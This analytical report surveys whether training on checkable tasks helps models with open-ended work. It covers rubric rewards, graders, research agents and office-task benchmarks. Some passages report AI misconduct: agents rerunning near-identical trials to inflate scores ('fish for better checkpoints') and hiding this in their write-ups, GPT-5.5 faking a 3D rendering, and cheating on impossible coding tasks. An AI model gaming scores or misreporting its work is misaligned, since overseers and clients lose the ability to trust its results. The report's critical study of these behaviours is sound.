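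Part of the improvement in conduct came from refusing more often. The model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals can't explain the result, because the model also did better where neither it nor the comparison model refused, on 19 of 20 evaluations and by 11 points on average. But seven of those 20 evaluations test traits that the model was trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 is about 6 points. On one evaluation of deceptive reasoning and one of scheming, the gain disappears when refusals are excluded, so most of the apparent progress there probably came from refusals.

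Other results in the paper also support only modest claims. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. In a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could catch misconduct, it cheated on impossible coding tasks almost as often as the standard model (47.3% against 49.7%). Whether trait training reduces cheating seems to depend on how the researchers measure it.

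Trait training may also protect a model against later damage. After training on the bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's scores on the three evaluations outside health fell by 7, 8 and 16 points, while the other model's fell by 27 to 46. The comparison is uneven because the other model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model just as hard to corrupt.

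The study is good evidence that the harms of training on checkable tasks aren't inevitable, and that conduct can carry over between subjects more readily than skill at law or medicine seems to. The improvement in conduct came from the 5% of training that used other criteria, so the study isn't evidence that checkable rewards improve conduct. Other attempts to instil good conduct have carried over less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its reasoning training. The effects tended to disappear after the reasoning training, and the choice of documents made little difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks.

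## Using graders and rubrics where no automatic check exists

OpenAI's conduct training scored each conversation against a list of criteria specific to that conversation. Developers use a similar method to train models directly on medical advice, essays and fiction, which have no automatic check. If the grader can tell good work from bad, comparing this direct training with training on code and math shows how much the code and math training does not teach about these tasks.

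### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. They used a language model to write a rubric for each question based on its reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric's criteria include recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours and explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

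Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall, which is a mistake the answer should avoid. Another language model, the grader, gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Then

reward = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

Suppose a manager asks for a short memo on whether to renew a warehouse lease, and the grader marks one attempt against this invented rubric:

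| Criterion | Label | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | Essential | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gives the correct deadline for notice | Essential | 1.0 | 1 |
| Compares the cost with another site | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mentions the disruption of moving | Optional | 0.3 | 0 |
| Avoids treating the landlord's spoken offer as binding | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 |

The memo earns 2.9 of 3.9 points, a reward of 0.74. GRPO compares this reward with those of other attempts, just as it compares passed and failed tests. If three other attempts earn 3.9, 2.0 and 1.0 points, the best memo gets an advantage of +1.35, this one gets +0.42, and the other two get −0.42 and −1.35. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 attempts per question.

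Training with a verifier is like using a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. A longer rubric allows partial credit, but the reward still depends only on the listed criteria. If a rubric lists five points that a memo should mention, a muddled memo that mentions all five would score 1.0, the same as one that a busy manager could act on.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. In one comparison they trained on part of the benchmark and tested on 1,000 other conversations.

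| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, grader gives an overall rating | 23.9 |
| RL, grader also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL, model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| RL, physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to a bare rating raised the score by about eight points, and adding both raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat the reference answer alone, but the scores were 32.0 and 31.7, too close to support that claim. Carefully weighting the criteria seems to matter little. In all three rubric runs in the table, the grader read the criteria and chose one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. In another test, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2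 to 38.8.

Some of what the model learned from training with science rubrics carried over to checkable work. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on ratings alone.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the tests. The physicians' rubrics constrain its grading on HealthBench, but part of the gain there could still come from answers that suit this grader.

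### Comparing drafts with each other

Saying which of two stories is better is easier than rating one out of ten, so Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) built the reward in *Writing-Zero* on comparisons. Their grader reads two drafts, writes principles that suit the request, criticises both drafts and scores each one. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs of Chinese texts for which people had chosen the better one. The grader's scores could be checked against those choices, so the grader itself learned from a verifiable reward.

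During training, the writing model produced 16 drafts, and one was picked at random as the reference. A draft scored +1 if the grader ranked it above the reference and −1 otherwise. Because the reference is one of the model's own drafts, it gets better as the model improves.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second writing model with an ordinary reward model that scores one draft at a time. The comparison model's answers sometimes degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on the public benchmark WritingBench, higher than Writing-Zero's 8.29. On the company's own test, which uses a scoring model that agrees well with human ratings, the comparison model scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84. About 22% of the comparison model's average answer explained how well it had met the request, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

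Surprisingly, the ordinary reward model picked the text people preferred in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, versus 57.5% for the comparing grader. A grader's accuracy on finished texts is apparently a poor guide to how reliable it stays when a model is trained to score well on it. But the two runs also used different update rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's effect.

People compared a related model, Writing-R1, with its starting model, which could already reason and follow instructions. On 166 requests, they rated Writing-R1 better 47 times, worse 13 times and equal 106 times. Against a version trained with the ordinary reward model, they rated it better 28 times, worse 18 times and equal 120 times, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

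### Changing the rubric during training

Training on even a sensible criterion stops helping if it goes on too long. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write stories that satisfied a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion rose throughout the 200 training steps, but overall quality, as judged by another model, rose for about 100 steps and then fell.

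Their remedy is to add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight drafts, a story that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71.

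A model can train itself this way because it recognises good stories more reliably than it writes them. When Qwen3-4B wrote several stories and picked one as the best, GPT-5.2 tended to judge that story better than a single draft. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training then makes the model's better attempts more common.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum-trained Qwen3-4B to the original model 70.5% of the time. The comparison with a model trained on a fixed rubric used GPT-5.2 as the judge instead, and it chose the curriculum-trained model's stories 71.4% of the time.

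In fiction, comparing drafts seems to matter more than adding criteria gradually. On a story benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the full method, which does both, beat the original model 73.9% of the time. A version that compared drafts using the whole rubric from the start won 69.6% of the time, and one that added criteria gradually but scored each draft on its own won only 55.7%. For medical advice, adding criteria gradually seems to matter more. The full method raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, and the version without comparisons raised it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a grader can score a medical criterion, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, without a second answer to compare, while a criterion like "a clear plot" is easier to judge by comparing drafts.

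Not every judge gave the trained model's stories higher rubric scores. On a second benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus chose them in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them an average rubric score of 40.0, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

### Rewards built from a good example

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grader during training with ordinary code that computes the reward. For each request, GPT-4o-mini writes reference answers, lists the key points and extracts a few keywords for each point. It also writes small programs that check style features such as length and formatting.

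For each key point, the code finds the longest sequence of keywords that the reference and the new answer share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list. If the reference uses "lease, deadline, penalty, renewal" and the answer uses "lease, penalty, deadline, renewal", the longest shared sequence has three keywords and the score is 0.75. An answer with 12 keywords, including those four in order, scores only 4/12. When the reward depended only on whether keywords were present, the model wrote extremely long answers and averaged 17.8 instead of 31.1 on five benchmarks of conversation and instruction following.

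The same score of 31.1 is slightly higher than the 30.5 from imitating ten times as many reference answers, and higher than the 28.3 from using a rubric grader modelled on Gunjal and colleagues'. Preparing the data cost $21.36 in model fees. Judge models and programs did all the scoring, so the study can't show that people would prefer the answers.

Jiang and colleagues also trained copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, on math with an ordinary verifier, so we can calculate transfer in both directions.

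| Training (10,000 prompts) | Math average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Math, verifier | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended requests, reference-based reward | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Math training raised scores on open-ended requests by 13.0 points, compared with 21.5 points for training directly on such requests, a transfer share of 0.60. In the other direction, training on open-ended requests produced 0.64 of the gain in math that math training did. Yin and colleagues' reward-model runs, which also started from a base model, gave similar shares for math training. Jiang and colleagues also improved a version that already followed instructions, from 29.3 to 36.4, but they didn't train that version on math for comparison.

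The mixed run matters most to developers. It used half as many open-ended prompts, yet kept 98% of the gain on open-ended tasks with no loss in math performance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites another experiment in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

### Whether solving problems makes a better judge

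Training on checkable tasks could also improve unverifiable work indirectly, by producing a better grader. A model that learns to find flaws in proofs might become better at finding them in business plans, and developers could then use it to score those plans. They could also train the model as a grader on math and code, where a verifier can check its judgments, before having it grade essays.

Many developers already have a place in their training pipelines for such a grader. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, reports that Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used explicit evaluation criteria in both data preparation and training. It also describes systems that train the rubric writer or the grader alongside the model. Transfer here depends on whether practice on checkable tasks improves the grader's judgment.

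Even within math, solving and judging are partly separate skills. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise each step of its reasoning as it worked. Rewarding only correct answers and the right format made the model modestly better at detecting its errors, and adding a reward for accurate criticism helped far more. Before reinforcement learning, the model called 4% of its answers wrong, although 29% were wrong. After training with the criticism reward, it called 21% wrong. The five-area comparison in *To Mix or To Merge* showed that training on several checkable subjects at once can also leave a model worse at judging its own reasoning.

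The evidence on whether graders work across subjects is less encouraging. Jia and colleagues tested two public reward models that choose the better answer about 95% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. On two sets of Chinese writing, the models agreed with human choices only 54% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. Language can't explain the drop, because both models scored above 90% on the Chinese part of a multilingual version of RewardBench. The company's own reward model, which was trained on the company's preference data, did clearly better, but its 63% to 65% agreement shows that these choices are hard to predict. A grader that reliably spots wrong answers may therefore be poor at predicting which essay readers will prefer.

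Judging skill may transfer more easily in the other direction. The grader that Jia and colleagues trained only on Chinese writing scored 87.4% on RewardBench, but they don't report its score before that training, so it may already have had most of the skill. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) provides slight evidence in favor of general graders. Its judge model, trained with verifiable rewards, wrote criticisms of answers to subjective questions, and other models revised their answers more successfully with these criticisms than with a rival judge's.

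The direct test would be to train a model on code and math alone and measure how often it agrees with expert readers about essays before and after that training. None of these studies does this. Reports that OpenAI had a general verifier that could score work in any field were still unconfirmed in April 2026.

### When the grader prefers machine writing

If a grader ranks machine writing above expert human writing, training on its scores will move a model further from the experts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether graders do this by removing one section from a published computer-science paper and asking a model to write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. In direct comparisons, the judges preferred the machine's section to the original between 63.5% and 84.6%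 of the time. When GPT-5.6 supplied the instructions for writing a rubric for each paper, the machine's section won every time.

The rubrics failed because they rewarded sections that crammed in all of the paper's claims, methods and results. The human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues repaired the rubrics by using the human originals as a standard. A model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics to raise the human scores relative to the machine scores. On papers not used in this process, the machine text went from scoring 4.2 points above the human originals to 2.8 points below them. The new rubrics reward selection, economy and staying within the section's purpose. They seem to track the quality of the writing and not only whether a machine wrote it, since the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers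 and only 0.37 for poor ones.

The repaired rubrics were still easy to over-optimise. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B against them, wrote new rubrics for its remaining faults, trained it again, and kept a third set of rubrics only for testing. On the scale used below, the human originals score 10.

| Rubrics | Before training | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, used in both rounds | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
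| Second set, used in the second round | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, never used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its scores had fallen sharply on the second set and had not improved on the third. A developer who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the training had worked very well. After the second round, the model had recovered its loss on the second set and improved on the unused rubrics.

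Small human tests also favoured the trained model. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred its sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, which took one round of training, they preferred the trained model's by 19 to 1. These margins are too wide to be due to chance, but the judges had built the method themselves.

The story scores rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the prose drifted in ways the grader did not detect. Sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals and 13 before training. The trained model also used about 60% more semicolons than the human authors. A simple program can measure these features, so Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric reward by a score for matching the human text. Because this checkable reward measured the text itself, it improved the unverifiable work. Average sentence length fell to 20 words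 and semicolon use returned to the human rate, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

In another experiment on stories, a writer model was trained to match human authors while a second model was trained to produce rubrics that distinguish its stories from theirs. Eventually the rubrics could no longer separate the two. Li and colleagues present this as a success, since it should happen when the model's stories become as good as the human ones. It can also happen when the rubric model stops producing criteria that capture the remaining differences. On the fixed story rubrics, the trained writer scored 6.0, well above its starting 2.8 but far below the human 10, so those rubrics still measured a difference that the trained rubric model's did not.

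How well rubrics work also depends on the strength of the grader. Even with the repaired rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked another model's stories and Wikipedia articles above the human-written ones, while stronger graders didn't. Li and colleagues partly blame a weak grader for their poor result on Wikipedia articles, where training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0.

### Necessary, or merely cheap

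Developers might train directly on open-ended work because practice at code and math doesn't improve it enough, or because direct training is an inexpensive way to add to the gains from that practice. Jiang and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, since math training alone produced 60% of the open-ended gain and a modest amount of direct training supplied nearly all the rest. But they started with a base model that hadn't yet learned to converse. In Yin and colleagues' runs, math training added far less to a model that already could, so direct training looks necessary for a company improving an existing assistant.

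Li and colleagues' results on stories point the same way. Commercial models scored between 3.6 and 6.8 on the repaired rubrics, and a 27-billion-parameter model scored higher than all of them after one round of direct training. This is limited evidence, because the small model had trained on those same rubrics and nobody outside the companies knows how much the others were trained on fiction. Rubrics also can't supply facts that a model lacks. On Wikipedia articles, which the models had to write from a title and a section heading, GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 and the trained model 4.0.

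Direct training is easy only where good answers or examples already exist. Gunjal and colleagues' results fell by four points when their rubric writer had no reference answer, Jiang and colleagues relied on a stronger model's answers, and Li and colleagues needed published work by good writers. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, and there may be no expert example for a new research direction or an unusual business plan.

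## Results on real research and business tasks

In 2025 and 2026, several groups had experts and clients judge leading commercial agents' work on research and business tasks. The results show how well the agents do these tasks, but only indirectly whether training on code and math helped, because developers keep their training mixtures secret.

### Research judged by its original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' answers as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The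 other asked for a detector that warns when the data fed to a model built for tables has changed in character.

Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and a few were accepted, but acceptance is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

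Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and access to the web. A separate subagent, which saw only the draft, reviewed it as a conference referee would. These are the scores that the human authors gave:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
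| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

### Sound engineering, poor judgment

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose.

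The agents also started with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ones. They had more trouble interpreting their results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

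Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but left the weak experiments in place. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

A reviewer that recognises weak research could supply the missing reward for training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

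Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. To check whether the harness was responsible, the researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness for the model. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset whose data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new.

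Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. But the papers scored only 1 and 2 out of 6, so the reviewers' bias would have to be large to explain why neither was acceptable.

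Opus 4.8 also led the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. A model can evidently be among the best at writing code that maintainers would merge and still not recognise when an experiment is too small to support its conclusion. This counts against strong transfer of judgment from coding to research, but it can't show how much worse the model would have been without the coding practice.

### Trying to match a human invention

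InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, measures whether a new training method raises a score. Reviewers can't argue about that as they can about whether a paper deserves publication. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's early results.

The researchers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each agent had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. People had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. The measure is

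share of the human gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower and some of the improvement came from outside the rules of the task. Comparing scores at similar running times and counting only the improvement within the rules reduces the figure to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

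Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a worthless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points, and an agent that reports only that run appears to have found an improvement. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new.

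The training data of two later models probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

Owen and Bye conclude that agents still struggle both to have ideas and to execute them. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' praise for the engineering, because execution means different things in the two studies. It can mean just getting an experiment to run, or it can include working out whether a bad result comes from a wrong idea, a bug in the code or settings that need adjusting. Fable 5.1 misread the evidence when it gave up on a method that works, much as the agents in the other study did when they dropped promising hypotheses after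 a small test.

InnovationEval also shows that research can be hard for agents even when a program can score the outcome. Cost is the obstacle to training on this task. At $2 per GPU-hour, one attempt would cost $6,000, and a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for each question, would cost $96,000. A developer can give an agent thousands of bug fixes to practise on but very few inventions. The result is based on only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

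GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues asked it for a paper, but it inflated the score when InnovationEval gave it one to raise. There were so few runs that the difference could be chance. Another possible explanation is that training against automatic scores taught the model to pursue a score whenever it had one.

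### How much research the developers say they have automated

AI companies' reports on their own research sound more impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, so a day of failed work counts as much as a day of successful work.

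OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The intern would therefore do the kind of work that agents did well in the outside studies, while people would keep the work that those agents did badly.

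The agents also need help within those tasks. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This suggests that researchers mostly delegate other kinds of work. It doesn't prove that agents plan badly, since a decision takes fewer words than a program.

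OpenAI's success rates rose between January and July 2026, but they exclude the work whose success is hardest to establish. An automatic classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks for which it could find a clear outcome.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and judge models in other studies have rated machine writing above that of human experts, so the rise needs confirmation from people who do the research.

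Anthropic has also published evidence on judgment. According to a summary by the news site gentic.news, its researchers compared the next step that a person chose in a research session with the one a model proposed. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the comparison was fair, models improved quickly at a skill that seems close to research judgment. But choosing a sensible next step is easier than recognising that a week's work should be discarded. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study often made sensible small corrections but never started over. The gentic.news summary lists choosing problems and recognising dead ends as the remaining human advantages.

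Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent reruns the code behind a published paper to reproduce its results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. The correct results are already known, so this rapid progress is consistent with large gains on checkable research tasks. Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points, but Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged those sessions.

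Outsiders can't check most of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Professional tasks with a clear brief

The best-known test of office work is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with tasks such as writing a legal brief, building a slide deck or forecasting sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. Expert graders compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

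Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* (2025) reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models against professionals rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. These results are much stronger evidence than a judge model's preference, because practising experts compared the work blind.

However, the tasks are a favourable sample of each job, because a GDPval prompt contains the brief, the data and the formatting rules. Models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on building relationships, working out what a client really wants, or making decisions that the data can't settle. Surge AI's coding agent had a similar advantage in training, because its tasks explicitly stated each requirement.

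By 2026, scores on the public tasks were much higher but harder to interpret. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, wrote a private extension to the benchmark. Mercor's leaderboard lists scores on both versions.

| Model | Public GDPval | Held-out extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | −13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | −24.2 |
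| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | −27.4 |

Every model did worse on the extension, perhaps because its tasks are harder. That alone wouldn't readily explain why Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on the new ones. The other four models may have practised on the public tasks or on close imitations of them. If so, their high public scores partly reflect direct practice, and treating those scores as evidence of transfer from coding would overestimate the transfer. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate, and a comparison of five models can't rule out other explanations.

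OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. These gains suggest that progress continued, but the figures for 2025 and 2026 shouldn't be read as one trend, because the two versions of GDPval contain different work and Mercor's scores aren't necessarily win rates.

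### Projects a client would pay for

Agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected projects that paid professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

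| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 2026 | 15.8% |

The best success rate rose sixfold in about eight months, but agents still failed on five projects out of six. The earlier figures, which came from a panel of 40 judges, are reported in Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The later figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

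Some of the increase came from the harness. For the 2026 results, the researchers ran the models in coding tools such as Claude Code and let them operate graphical programs. The Decoder, a news site, reports that each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. Measuring how much of the gain came from the models would require rerunning the 2025 models in this setup.

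An agent that can write programs can also use them to edit audio, draw a building or make an animation. Better coding could therefore raise the automation rate even if the agent's taste in design hadn't improved. That lack of improvement may not matter to a client who wants a working website, but it will matter to one who wants an attractive logo.

Human judges are especially important here because an agent can make bad work look finished. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and a judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice. A judge model given only the finished image would probably have missed it.

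GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare agents' work with professionals' work. In 2025, Opus 4.1 came close to parity on GDPval, while the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap comes from the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, while the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which can require many hours in specialised software and a set of files that all have to work. Neither score is a general rate at which AI can do people's jobs.

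### Longer projects and stricter standards

AA-Briefcase, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, simulates knowledge work that lasts several weeks. An agent has to find what it needs in thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. A rubric lists what the finished work must contain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best-performing model, Fable 5, met every rubric criterion on only 3% of tasks.

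An agent can score that low and still produce useful work. If a task has 20 criteria and an agent has an 84% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. A manager might still use such a draft after fixing what it missed. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria, so many of the failures weren't near misses.

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It has more than 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that every agent in the original study, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a version that gives partial credit, which means an agent can gain many points without completing any more tasks.

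In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Two of the models had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The evaluation dates from November 2026, so the finding applies to recent models. However, it comes from one small employer with demanding research jobs, and an ordinary office might set a lower standard.

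Running a business tests how well an agent handles the consequences of its earlier decisions. If it orders too much stock in March, it has less money in June. Corecraft, the simulated shop in which Surge AI trained an agent, doesn't test this, because each task is a separate customer request. Profit also provides an automatic score, so a developer could train agents in a simulated business without defining good judgment. But the agent might learn to deal only with the simulation's particular customers and suppliers, as agents trained in a single environment usually did.

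In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The agent considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, wrote the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

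This is an impressive amount of work from one request, and it includes choosing what to do, which the research agents struggled to do well. But the plan, though polished, will only succeed as a business if customers decide over the following year that the newsletter is worth paying for. Until then, Mollick's opinion is the only assessment of the plan.

### Business and coding over the same months

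If training agents on coding tasks makes them better at business tasks, their scores on both should tend to rise together. The tests with human judges can't show whether they do. A six-fold increase from 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index isn't three times as much progress as a doubling from 30% to 60% on a coding test, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the coding score has less room to rise.

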